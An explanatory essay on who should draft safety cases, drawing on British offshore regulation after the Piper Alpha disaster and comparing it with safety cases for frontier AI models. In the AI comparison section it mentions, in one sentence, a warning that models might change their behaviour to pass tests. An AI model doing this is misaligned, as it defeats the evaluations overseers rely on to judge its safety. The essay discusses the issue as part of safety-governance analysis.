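# Who should write a safety case: the developer or operator, a third party, an opposing team or the regulator

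## What a safety case is and the separate jobs in producing one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, nuclear plants, railways and self-driving cars, usually before a big decision such as whether to start operating. More recently, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning models at or near the limit of current capability.

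*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system and use the case covers, and which changes would make the case out of date. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims and explain why the objective follows if those claims hold. The evidence supports the smallest claims, and can include test results, calculations, operating records or expert judgement.

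A safety case includes an argument that its evidence shows the system is safe, whereas a file of good test results leaves the reader to work out whether it does. The burden of proof is on whoever claims the system is safe. The UK's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe" in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors.

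Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they prevent accidents. Such evidence is hard to gather for rare disasters. Most practitioners think the method works. Critics think it creates false confidence, because a good case is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review.

### A goal in place of a rule

Safety cases go with goal-setting regulation, which states the required safety result and leaves the method to the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the case. Older rules prescribed the method. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every design rule without examining whether its plant as a whole was safe. Regulation in the British North Sea became goal-setting after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988.

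Leakage limits for one type of valve show the difference between a limit fixed in guidance and one the duty holder works out for itself. A riser is the pipe that connects a seabed pipeline to a platform, and British law requires an emergency shutdown valve on all but the narrowest risers of hazardous pipelines. Guidance under rules that Britain has since revoked limited the leak through a shut valve to one standard cubic metre of gas a minute, or six kilograms of oil. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, no longer imposes a limit. Under HSE's *Riser emergency shut down valve (ESDV) leakage assessment*, an undated guide for inspectors, each duty holder sets its own maximum by working out what a leak of that size would do on its own platform. It may take into account distance, open and well-ventilated decks, and automatic protection such as emergency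 venting of the pipework, but not water or foam deluge or anything that relies on people using hoses. Inspectors still use the old figure as a threshold above which they can refer a leak to HSE's fire and explosion specialists.

A safety case lets the duty holder work to a limit that fits its platform, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a rule. A rule is short and public, so an outsider can see whether a company has obeyed it. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case may be long, technical and partly confidential, and that a weak one can get through because a regulator has to judge it. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also develop less expertise of its own. Buhl and colleagues still favour safety cases for frontier AI, mainly because nobody yet knows which rules would work and the developers hold most of the relevant knowledge.

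A fixed limit leaves little to argue about. A goal leaves a good deal, and so it begins to matter who does the arguing.

### Six jobs

"Who writes the safety case?" sounds like a question about one task. There are at least six:

- bearing the legal duty, which means answering in law for the case and for running the system as the case describes;
- supplying the evidence;
- drafting the argument, which means choosing the claims, selecting the evidence and writing the text (whoever does this is the author);
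- challenging the argument, by looking for what is wrong or missing;
- deciding whether the case is good enough for the system to go ahead;
- keeping the case up to date as the system and its surroundings change.

British offshore law divides these jobs among several parties. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a production platform is its duty holder. It must prepare the case, submit it at least six months before starting up, and wait for the competent authority (for oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly) to accept it. An independent verifier examines the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents, but may not check anything he or she has been responsible for. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about its list of that equipment. It must also follow the procedures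 in the case and review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The authority can order a revision at any time. If the revision does not satisfy the authority, it can suspend the case, which shuts the platform down.

The independent verifier has very little legal responsibility. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, inspectors' guidance on the previous version of the law, states that the verifier has no duties under those regulations and that the operator or owner must run an effective verification scheme. Contractors are in much the same position. An operator may hire specialists, but its safety case must show how its own managers would notice if the specialists failed.

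Companies can also give the drafting to someone else, and often have. ONR holds the duty holder legally responsible for a nuclear safety case and its adequacy, and wants the managers who run the facility to understand the case so that they own it in more than name. Its guide also repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that developing a case and attacking its assumptions take different skills, and that the skills for attacking them are too often missing.

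For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe several things a third party could do: contribute a piece of evidence such as a governance audit, repeat a single test at the reviewer's request, or review the entire case. People could call any of these "independent involvement", but they give the outsider very different amounts of influence over the conclusion.

### One claim on a gas platform

A safety case for a platform might include the claim that if gas escapes, the riser valve will cut off the supply in time. "In time" needs a definite meaning, such as before a fire can spread to the refuge where the crew shelters. The claim then breaks down into smaller ones: the detectors pick up the leak and send the signal, the valve closes fast enough, the closed valve lets little enough gas through, and the gas already in the platform's pipework vents or burns off before the fire spreads.

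The operator is the legal duty holder, but it can be hard to tell which operator is responsible for a pipeline riser's emergency shutdown valve. The valve sits where the pipeline meets a platform, and different companies may run the two. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves*, a February 2008 notice on inspections over the previous two years, lists unclear lines of responsibility between these companies among its concerns.

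The evidence comes largely from people on the platform who close the valve and time it. *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Goff, 2016) reports a survey of British duty holders, whose most common standard was closure within 60 seconds. The survey found 68 failures in an estimated 5,500 tests over seven years, or 1.2 per cent, against an industry standard of 1 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because the failures come from only the 22 of 29 duty holders who responded, while the estimate of tests covers every such valve in British waters. About a third of the failures in the survey happened outside testing, when the valve was needed in operation.

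The records behind such figures can be poor. HSE's inspectors found missing data, leak tests at pressures well below the pipeline's maximum, and valves that failed their first test but went back into normal service after staff re-tested them until they passed. An author can truthfully report such a valve as a pass, using the last test, or as a failure, using the first. The first result is the one that bears on the claim, because the crew gets only one attempt in an emergency, but nothing in the raw data forces the author to choose it. The author also decides whether 60 seconds is the right figure for this platform or just the usual one.

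Two parties challenge the operator's work. The verifier examines the valve, its design documents and its tests, while HSE's specialists examine the method behind the fire and leak calculations. An operator could satisfy the verifier but not HSE's specialists if the valve is sound but a calculation puts the refuge in the wrong place.

The competent authority then decides whether to accept the safety case for the platform as a whole. Under the 2005 rules, HSE told its inspectors that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe" and that to "demonstrate" something in a safety case is to show it, which is less than proving it. Acceptance rested on the information in the document, without verification, so HSE treated an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention. The authority therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the case. After acceptance, the operator still makes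 smaller decisions, such as whether to keep producing while a valve is only partly working.

Keeping the case up to date is mostly dull work, and much of what goes wrong happens at this stage. Nearly half of the failed valves in Goff's survey were more than 20 years old, and 45 per cent had failed before. Staff had returned 29 of them to service after only working them back and forth or greasing them. Many duty holders had recorded only "pass" or "fail". Goff wanted them to record closing times and leak rates so that they could see a valve getting worse before it failed. HSE's leakage guide suggests warning levels for the same purpose, with investigation at perhaps 25 per cent of the maximum leak and repair at perhaps 50 per cent.

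Even an up-to-date safety case does not guarantee that people work the way it describes. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports this problem in a related area, the procedures for safely isolating equipment before people work on it. It quotes the inspector Scott Templeton as saying that most operators have broadly sound procedures but that people do not follow them. Changing who writes the safety case would not fix this unless writing it changes how the people who run the plant behave.

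### The parallel claim about an AI model

A safety case might also claim that an AI model cannot give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do the harm. It is structured like the valve claim. The author lists the abilities that serious help would require, sets a threshold for each, reports tests in which the model fell short, and explains why those tests would have detected the ability if the model had it.

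All six jobs reappear. The developer bears the legal duty wherever a law creates one. The evidence might include tests of the model's knowledge, reports from outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it, and studies of whether people do better at a relevant task with the model than without it. The author has to justify the thresholds, which is probably the hardest part of the draft, because nothing measures "serious help" the way a stopwatch measures time. An internal team or an outside body can challenge the case. Senior managers decide, or a regulator does if it has the power. The case goes out of date quickly, because users find better ways to prompt a model and developers train it further. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a margin for a year of better prompting and some further training, after which the developer must prepare a new case. In 2024 they expected inability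 arguments to serve mainly for early cases. As models crossed the thresholds, they expected that developers would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model can be trusted.

Like an oil operator, an AI developer has the system, the data and the staff. Outsiders see a model later than its developer does and usually know less about how it was built and tested. Buhl and colleagues add that some of what the staff know is tacit and hard to pass on, even under a duty to share information. If operators write their own safety cases because they know the most, the same reason seems to apply to AI developers.

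It applies less well than it first appears, because nobody understands a model the way engineers understand a valve. Goff could sort valve failures by cause, attributing 24 to corrosion and 23 to sticking. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, developers had no comparable account of why a model does what it does. Buhl and colleagues also warned that models might change their behaviour to pass tests. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an undated post for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. A model's uses are also open-ended. Engineers can list the ways a riser valve might fail at its one task, but a chatbot on general release has as many tasks as its users can think of. A developer can narrow the scope by making the case for one application at a time, but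 then it has to keep the model inside that application.

So the developer's advantage over outsiders may lie more in access than in understanding. This matters for deciding who should do which job, because a contract or a law can give an outsider access but not the understanding that comes from running a plant for twenty years. But the people who trained a model know things about it that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about.

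Of the six jobs, drafting is the hardest to assign. It draws on everything that people at the developer or operator know, which is a reason to leave it with them, but it also gives them the most room to choose a test that the system passed.

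## Why the Piper Alpha inquiry made operators write their own

Britain gave the drafting of offshore safety cases to operators in 1992, on the advice of Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. Cullen had spent 13 months examining how one operator failed to understand the dangers of its own platform, and he still wanted operators to do the analysis. His reasons, and those that regulators have added since, are the main defence of the arrangement. Some of them support it better than others.

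### The fire and the two failures behind it

Occidental Petroleum ran Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. At about ten in the evening on 6 July 1988, an explosion shook the platform, and a large oil fire followed within seconds. Smoke and flames kept many of the 226 people on board from reaching the survival craft, according to *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990). The disaster killed 167 men, 165 of them workers from the platform and two of them rescuers, according to *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992). Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses to the sea, or jumped.

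The inquiry traced the explosion to a leak of condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas. Vielvoye (1990), who covered the findings for the trade magazine *Oil & Gas Journal*, reports the sequence Cullen thought most likely. One of two condensate pumps cut out, and the night shift tried to start the other, which was down for maintenance. They did not know that a pressure safety valve was missing from its pipework, or that the plate covering the gap was not leak-tight. Nobody had told them at the evening shift handover. The permit-to-work system, the paperwork meant to stop one job on a platform from endangering another, had also failed.

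The first explosion knocked out the main power and the control room, and the fire water failed soon afterwards. Occidental kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving work, a practice peculiar to Piper Alpha that it had continued despite a recommendation to stop. Scale would have blocked many of the deluge heads even if water had been available. This was an old problem, but the company had not yet replaced the pipework.

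On the day Cullen's report was published, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen blamed Occidental's senior managers for being too easily satisfied that all was well (Hansard, 1990). They took the absence of complaints about the permit system as a sign that it worked, although it had already failed once, in a fatal accident in 1987 for which Occidental paid a fine. Cullen later said, in remarks reported by the trade news site Energy Voice, that managers had rejected as impractical both fireproofing for the structure and subsea isolation valves, which shut off a pipeline at the seabed. They relied instead on the emergency shutdown valves and a limited deluge system, and the first explosion wrecked both. They had never assessed the platform's hazards systematically, and went by what Cullen called "a qualitative opinion".

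The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, had done little better. Cullen found its inspections in June 1987 and June 1988 "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" and said they had missed clear-cut deficiencies. There were too few inspectors. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, asked Wakeham to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, though the two men may well have been counting different groups. Cullen doubted that more inspections of this kind would have been enough, because he questioned whether they could ever show how well an operator managed safety. According to Wakeham, Cullen found no evidence that the department had put production first.

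### From the first recommendation to the 1992 Regulations

Cullen's report, published in November 1990 as Cm 1310, made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The case would show that the company had an adequate system for managing safety, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that the crew would have a temporary refuge and a safe way off. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* calls this the central recommendation. By its count, 57 of the recommendations were for HSE to carry out, 40 for operators, eight for the industry as a whole and one for the owners of standby vessels.

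Nuclear sites already needed a safety case under their licences. Since 1984, the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (CIMAH) Regulations had required a similar document from hazardous plants on land. Those regulations followed an explosion at Flixborough in England and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy. Wilkinson (2002), an official in Australia's offshore safety section, says in the seminar paper *Safety Cases* that the offshore industry had been "insulated" from this development.

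The government accepted every recommendation at once. In April 1991 it moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to a new division of HSE. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the division's head, describes the next steps. HSE's parent commission published draft regulations in February 1992, and more than 100 companies, unions and other bodies commented. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 followed in November and took effect in May 1993. Installations already operating could continue without an accepted case until 30 November 1995, provided the operator had submitted one.

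Two sets of regulations have since replaced the first, in 2006 and 2015, and both kept the duty holder responsible for preparing the case. The first regulations required operators to submit periodic revisions. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that an accepted case now lasts for the lifetime of the installation, and that the duty holder submits a summary each time it carries out a thorough review. The competent authority has been called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator since Britain left the European Union.

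### The Robens principle

The oldest argument for putting the operator in charge comes from *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the report of a committee on workplace safety led by Lord Robens. The report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which still underlies British safety law. The committee held that the main responsibility for preventing accidents lies with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It thought apathy was the chief cause of accidents, and that a thick rulebook made people more apathetic because they came to see safety as the job of the state and its inspectors.

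If an outsider writes the safety case, the people who run the plant may come to see safety as the outsider's responsibility. In his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, Cullen (1996) recalls that the expert committee set up after Flixborough said that strict licensing similarly tended to shift responsibility away from the operator.

The Robens committee supported the principle with a survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966. The inspectors recorded 270 reportable accidents and traced only 50 of them, about 19 per cent, to clear breaches of the regulations. Most of the accidents involved habits of work, untidy sites and human error, and the inspectors thought further regulations would not have helped. This is a good reason to doubt that more rules would prevent falls and dropped tools. It is much weaker evidence about who should analyse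 a fire that might happen once in the life of a platform, because workers and managers cannot learn about such a fire from daily experience.

A company can also control a risk that someone else has written about. A shipping company must keep its ships off the rocks, but it navigates by charts that other people drew. Wakeham told Parliament that the primary responsibility for safety "has always been, and will always remain, with the operator". If that is right, Occidental was already responsible before the disaster, and this had not been enough to make it look for its hazards.

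Under Cullen's scheme, an operator had to set out how it would run its platform safely, and it could be prosecuted if it did not follow the procedures it had described. In his lecture Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". This gives a practical reason for operators to write their own safety cases, since a company can hardly complain that its own procedures don't suit its platform. But a company that commits an offence by breaking a promise also has a reason to promise as little as it can, so somebody outside the company needs to say when the promises are too weak.

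### Knowledge of the plant and presence on it

Wilkinson's paper also argues that only the operator can have the detailed knowledge needed to run an installation safely. It adds that the regulator "can never be there all the time", and would not be responsible for running the plant even if it were.

Piper Alpha fits poorly with the argument that operators should write the safety case because they know their installation best. Somebody at Occidental knew about the scale in the deluge pipes, and somebody knew that the safety valve was off, though the men who started the pump did not. But it seems nobody had worked out what a big fire would do to the platform. *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, a paper on HSE's record with such calculations, reports considerable evidence at the inquiry that the platform's hazards were neither understood nor properly evaluated. The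 company had many facts that an outsider would have struggled to collect, but it had not put them together.

Writing a safety case should help most where nobody has done the analysis, because the author has to do it or leave a visible gap. It may also help bring together what different people know. It does less about an old problem like the blocked deluge heads, which the company still has to spend money to fix.

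Outsiders could also find safety problems. Cullen described some of the deficiencies that the inspectors missed as readily ascertainable, so a more careful visitor would have found them. He and his assessors came to understand the platform's weaknesses better than its managers had shown they did. But they had 13 months, a great many witnesses and evidence from the disaster to guide them, and a regulator could not give every platform that much attention.

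Operators were also short of people who knew how to do the analysis. Wendes (1992), in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases*, describes how BP prepared safety cases for its existing installations. The central team reached about 30 full-time staff in 1991, with about ten more working full time at the installations. When the draft regulations called for more quantified risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and what harm they would do, BP decided that it would need four consultancies working in parallel to meet the deadline.

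The operator's knowledge of the plant is spread among its employees and contractors. Wilkinson wants the workforce involved because workers know what happens in practice and why. If they are afraid to mention it, the operator loses part of the knowledge that is supposed to qualify it to write the safety case. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1991), the MP Chris Mullin said contract workers feared having "not required back" put on their files if they asked questions about safety. Wakeham asked for evidence and said the government would not tolerate victimisation. The following year Parliament gave offshore safety representatives protection against dismissal for doing their job, as Cullen had recommended.

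The argument from presence was originally about the number of workplaces. The Robens committee thought it plainly impracticable to inspect hundreds of thousands of them much more often. The North Sea had a couple of hundred installations, and a government could presumably have paid for an inspector to live on each one. Wilkinson's point about responsibility still holds, because a resident inspector would still be watching somebody else run the plant.

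But being there every day matters more for running a platform than for writing its safety case. The information about the safety valve went missing at a shift handover, a few hours before the explosion. A document written months earlier could have prescribed a better handover, but the men on shift would still have had to carry it out. The people on the platform didn't usually write the first safety cases either. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), an account by an HSE inspector, says that onshore project teams generally managed the work, with extensive help from consultants. Wilkinson argues that staff who help prepare a case can see why a procedure exists, and so are more likely to follow it. That is plausible, but it depends on how a company does the drafting, and an operator that keeps the work in an onshore office gets little of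 the benefit.

### The company as its own first reader

Cullen wrote that the main purpose of a safety case is for each company to carry out a formal safety assessment and so assure itself that its operations are safe. "Only secondarily is it a matter of demonstrating this to the regulatory body." This is his most direct argument on drafting, and it appears in paragraph 17.35, quoted by Wendes, in the safety assessment chapter of the report's second volume. Cullen added that the workforce and the public could legitimately expect the demonstration, and that it gave the regulator a sound basis for its work.

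If the company is the first reader of a safety case, it matters who does the analysis. A regulator could write an excellent analysis of a platform and leave its managers knowing no more than before. Barrell told the industry in 1992 that a safety case would also help operators understand and control their own risks, and was not simply, or even mainly, a way for HSE to monitor them.

Companies found this order of priorities hard to keep. Wendes says BP soon realised that HSE's position would affect its methods, and spent the period piecing together what that position would be. BP wanted to do the work the way it thought best, but it also had to guess what HSE would accept. A company that writes a safety case both for itself and for a regulator that can shut its plant will probably write more and more for the regulator.

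Self-assurance had also been a problem at Occidental. Its managers believed that a catastrophic fire would not happen, and they had formed that opinion in a way that could not easily have shown them they were wrong. Cullen asked for a systematic assessment that might give an unwelcome answer, followed by regular audits to check that people were doing what the safety case described. The operator would carry out the audits and the regulator would review them. According to Barrell, the auditors had to be independent of line management.

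The findings about Occidental give a good deal of support to the idea that operators should write safety cases because the law has to make them find out about their own installations, but little to the idea that they should write them because they already know best. Wilkinson makes both arguments in his 2002 paper. He says that the operator of an installation "will always know it better than any regulator", and that the purpose of requiring a safety case is to make sure the operator knows it better still. He adds that preparing the case was sometimes the first time an operator had systematically analysed how its installation was designed, built and run.

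These two ideas lead to different regimes. If operators already know their hazards, a safety case mostly records what they know, and the regulator can read it with some trust. If they have to be made to find out, they need a deadline and a reader who can tell a real analysis from a confident opinion, because a company that was superficial about its hazards can be just as superficial in writing about them. Occidental was one company, though, and Wakeham insisted that the disaster did not show that the industry was badly run. He said that Cullen had based his recommendations on the best existing practice. Wendes also says that BP had recognised for years that good engineering, approved standards and inspection would not by themselves reveal every route to a major accident. Cullen was in effect requiring every operator to do what the better ones had already begun to do.

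After the disaster the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on their platforms or move existing ones closer to the sea. Cullen did not also require subsea isolation valves, although many in the industry expected him to. Vielvoye reports that he instead left each operator to show that it had provided adequately against the hazards of its risers and pipelines. As a result of their assessments, operators installed another 57 subsea isolation systems at a cost of more than £250 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The assessments were not the only reason, since the operators had all just seen what burning pipelines could do to a platform. Still, companies that worked through the question often reached a different answer from Occidental, which had dismissed the valves as impractical without assessing them.

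### What ownership did not mean

Offshore operators wrote their own safety cases, but the regulator, HSE, decided whether to accept them. On land, under the CIMAH regulations, HSE could keep asking a company to improve its report but never formally accepted it. Cullen recommended a stricter system for the North Sea because of the particular hazards there. From May 1993, when the new regulations took effect, an operator needed HSE's acceptance before it could lawfully run a new installation. Wakeham described the regulator's role as probing the assessments and controls, auditing the operator's monitoring and testing the actual results.

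Barrell defended acceptance by pointing out that onshore reports only had to supply information, whereas an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would be odd to require a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He also thought people offshore deserved the extra assurance because they work in exposed, isolated places where a fire can spread fast. He rejected the suggestion that operators should be free to negotiate everything case by case, with no minimum standards. Wilkinson later took the same position in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, his reply to a critique by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. He wrote that the duty holder decides the contents and arguments, but the regulator scrutinises them.

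Acceptance is in slight tension with the Robens principle. If licensing encourages a company to leave responsibility with the state, acceptance could do so too, because a manager can say that HSE passed the document. HSE says that acceptance does not mean an installation is safe, partly to prevent that excuse.

The state still had to pay for expertise under this arrangement. Barrell reported that the government had pledged to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The new division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and aimed to have about 400 by 1994. According to Wilkinson, the regulator needs good people because an operator prepares its case rigorously when it knows that a competent regulator will challenge a poor one.

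It is difficult to tell from the results how hard HSE pressed operators. By the deadline in November 1995 it had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none. Baily says that HSE accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvement programmes, which suggests that the threat of refusal had some force. Wilkinson would expect a credible threat to work this way, without being used often. But Baily also says that operators could not have finished all the necessary improvements in time, so HSE was often accepting a promise. Both sides knew that refusing a case on the last day would have meant shutting down a working platform.

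## What operators learned by writing, and what outside drafting lost

By the time HSE read an offshore safety case, the operator had spent months on the analysis behind it. Wilkinson thinks this work did more for safety than the finished document, because operators found and fixed problems they hadn't known about. If he is right, an operator that pays someone else to write its safety case may get a good document and miss most of the benefit.

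### What the analysis turned up

In BP's fire studies, according to Wendes, analysts first divided a platform into areas and listed the sections of plant that valves could isolate. They then modelled the worst credible fire and explosion in each area, estimated the damage and looked for critical weaknesses. In separate studies they checked whether the emergency systems would survive such accidents, whether smoke or gas could get in through doors and ventilation, and whether the crew could still escape. BP wanted to know all the hazards before it considered remedies, and preferred preventing accidents to limiting their effects.

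Because the analysts have to go through the whole platform, they look at equipment that has never given trouble. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform that had later taken on an extra pipeline from another field. While preparing the safety case, staff realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework, which carries oil or gas away when the pressure gets too high, had no emergency shutdown valves. A break in this pipework would have had major consequences, and the operator made changes costing about £6 million.

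Another operator began to rethink its living quarters as soon as it saw that safety case regulations were coming. It put new quarters on a separate support structure, linked to the rest of the complex by a 70-metre bridge. It chose the bridge's length based on the predicted effects of a riser failure. Wilkinson also mentions onshore companies that, while writing reports under newer major-hazard rules, found they could keep smaller stocks of dangerous substances. They found this before HSE had examined their reports.

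Wilkinson supports safety cases and picked these examples himself, so we can't infer from them how often writing one uncovered anything. An outside engineer with the same drawings might also have noticed the unprotected pipework. But only the operator could spend the £6 million, and managers may act faster on a problem their own staff have found.

Operators could use risk analysis to find out whether something was dangerous, but they could also use it to justify making no changes. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block. A quantified risk assessment indicated that no changes were necessary, although good engineering practice suggested otherwise. The platform eventually got stronger blast walls, better pipe supports and an automatic system for venting the gas.

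### The 1995 evaluation

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combines five studies. HSE staff did two, using the agency's records. Aberdeen University and its research company did the other three, because HSE wanted some independence and thought people would answer an outsider more frankly.

| Study | Done by | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
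| Senior managers | Aberdeen | Interviews with 78 managers at 21 duty holders and four contractors | Wide support for safety cases |
| Costs | Aberdeen | Figures from 19 of the same duty holders | £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion across the industry by the end of 1995 |
| Workforce | Aberdeen | 1,102 questionnaires from workers flying offshore | 72 per cent more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks |
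| Submission and assessment | HSE | Records up to March 1995 | All 216 cases for existing installations in on time |
| Risk | HSE | Risk figures from 13 safety cases | Predicted deaths down by about 70 per cent |

The most striking result, a 70 per cent fall in expected deaths, also needs the most careful reading. HSE added up the deaths that operators expected before and after their planned improvements, using 13 safety cases that contained enough figures. The total fell from four a year to 1.19, with three old platforms accounting for 82 per cent of the drop. Operators' staff and contractors had done the calculations, so HSE was judging whether safety cases worked by using estimates from the safety cases themselves. It had not tested whether the 13 installations represented the industry, and some of the improvements had not yet been made.

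HSE also could not separate the effect of the Regulations from that of everything else that followed Piper Alpha. The companies in the cost study had committed about £878 million to safety between 1988 and 1992, before the Regulations took effect. More than half went on emergency shutdown valves, which a separate 1989 law required. The companies may have spent some of the rest in anticipation of the Regulations, since the industry had read Cullen's report. Nine of the 21 duty holders said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 gave most of the credit to Cullen's report.

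The spending at least shows that the regime produced more than documents. Between 1992 and 1995 the same companies committed about £135 million to preparing safety cases and about £780 million to improving their installations. However, the improvements included £202 million for temporary refuges, which Cullen had already told operators to provide.

The favourable opinions of managers and regulators are weak evidence of whether a safety regime prevents rare accidents. Most managers will never see a major platform fire, whether the regime is good or bad, and Occidental's managers had also been satisfied with their safety arrangements. Managers are more reliable about what they learned. Some told the Aberdeen researchers that risk assessment had identified risks they hadn't known about, and one said the Regulations "forced us to go back to first principles".

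HSE's records also show what operators had missed or failed to explain. By March 1995 its assessors had sent 588 formal notes raising concerns that would or might prevent acceptance. In a sample of cases, about a tenth of the notes led to engineering changes or significant changes in management, and the rest led only to clarification or extra information. The assessors found fundamental flaws in the risk assessment for one drilling rig, and the owner had to do much more work on it. The owner of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE raised the risk of the moorings failing. HSE thought that the prospect of a critical reader might have improved safety at least as much as the assessment itself, but said this was hard to measure.

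Most of the later studies also rely on opinion. *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), which AUPEC of Aberdeen produced for HSE, followed up the 1995 work. Wilkinson reports that it gave more detail on failures as well as successes and was still favourable overall. When HSE reviewed the 2015 Regulations, it surveyed and interviewed duty holders, safety representatives and its own inspectors, and concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose".

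Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, looked instead at oil and gas leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for the number, type, age, location and water depth of the installations, they found that leaks fell by 3 to 4 per cent a year. But the regime was already in force in 1995, so they had no earlier period for comparison, and they had no data on what operators spent on maintenance. The downward trend also stopped being statistically significant when they added the oil price to the model, perhaps because the price rose over much of the same period, making the two effects hard to separate. They credit both the companies and the regulator with the decline. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if the industry had been improving anyway.

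The evidence that operators learned by writing their own safety cases is therefore mostly testimony and a few good examples. That is enough to believe that they learned, but not to say how many accidents this prevented.

### BP and its consultants

BP had to assess 28 installations at once, 26 of them already in service. At one point it had about eight months to complete evacuation studies for 25 installations. Wendes says the fire studies should logically have come first, since the value of an escape route depends on how well it would hold up in a fire, but the deadline for the evacuation studies made this impossible.

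A central team was the efficient way to do this much work with few experts, but Wendes thought that handing a finished document to the people operating an installation would defeat the aim of having them "own" its safety case. BP compromised by having the central team develop the methods and prepare a pilot case for one platform, Forties Charlie, and then passing the work to the groups running the installations. By 1992 the central team had shrunk to four people, while more than 20 were working full time in the installation groups.

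BP still needed consultants for the calculations. It wanted them to be consistent, but without so many instructions that they lost interest. It insisted mainly that they pay proper attention to damage to the refuge, access to it and evacuation. It also refused to use some "black box" software, which produces risk figures without helping anyone understand how an accident would develop. Wendes calls it an uphill struggle to stop safety cases from turning into masses of probabilities. Such numbers look authoritative, he says, and people soon forget the assumptions behind them. He was writing in the middle of the process and could not yet say how much the workforce would gain from it.

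Other operators also came to rely less on outsiders. HSE reports that most duty holders had contracted out their quantified risk assessment because it was so technical, but that many had since moved away from this. Two of the reasons were that in-house specialists understood how the company worked and were available to answer questions after delivering their report. A consultant may be on another job by the time a platform manager needs to know what the assessment means for next month's maintenance.

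### Safety cases that stayed on the shelf

In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) describe offshore safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that most of the workforce never reads. Both worked for a consultancy, and they ask whether the regime has become a way of keeping consultants "busy in well-paid jobs".

The regulator and the law, as well as consultants, made safety cases longer. Wilkinson says HSE's inspectors at first pressed for a lot of detail, so that they could judge the argument and take action against an operator that did not do what it had promised. The law grew from 17 regulations in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Thompson and Taylor explain that a safety case has to contain everything a reader needs to check it against the regulations, so each of the regulator's specialists looks for the details of their own subject. The description of the management system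 alone can run to well over 100 pages. Some of the required information, such as room temperatures and washing facilities, has little to do with major accidents. An operator that wrote its whole safety case itself would face the same demands. Thompson and Taylor suggest giving the regulator the full version and the workforce a shorter one.

Outside drafting also meant that the writers might know very little about the equipment they were describing. Haddon-Cave (2017) led the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he recalls finding that military project teams routinely paid consultants to write safety cases for equipment that the consultants had little practical knowledge of and might never have seen. The results were long and hard to read, and often ended up as "shelf-ware". He thought some of the length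 was there to justify the consultants' fees.

His answer was six principles: a safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". By "home-grown" he meant that the armed services and their regulator should draw up and maintain it, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He wanted the services to take this work back from the manufacturer. The principle favours the people who operate and maintain a system, who are not always the people who built it. A company that both trains an AI model and runs it for the public would qualify as builder and operator, but it may know little about what happens to the model inside a customer's product.

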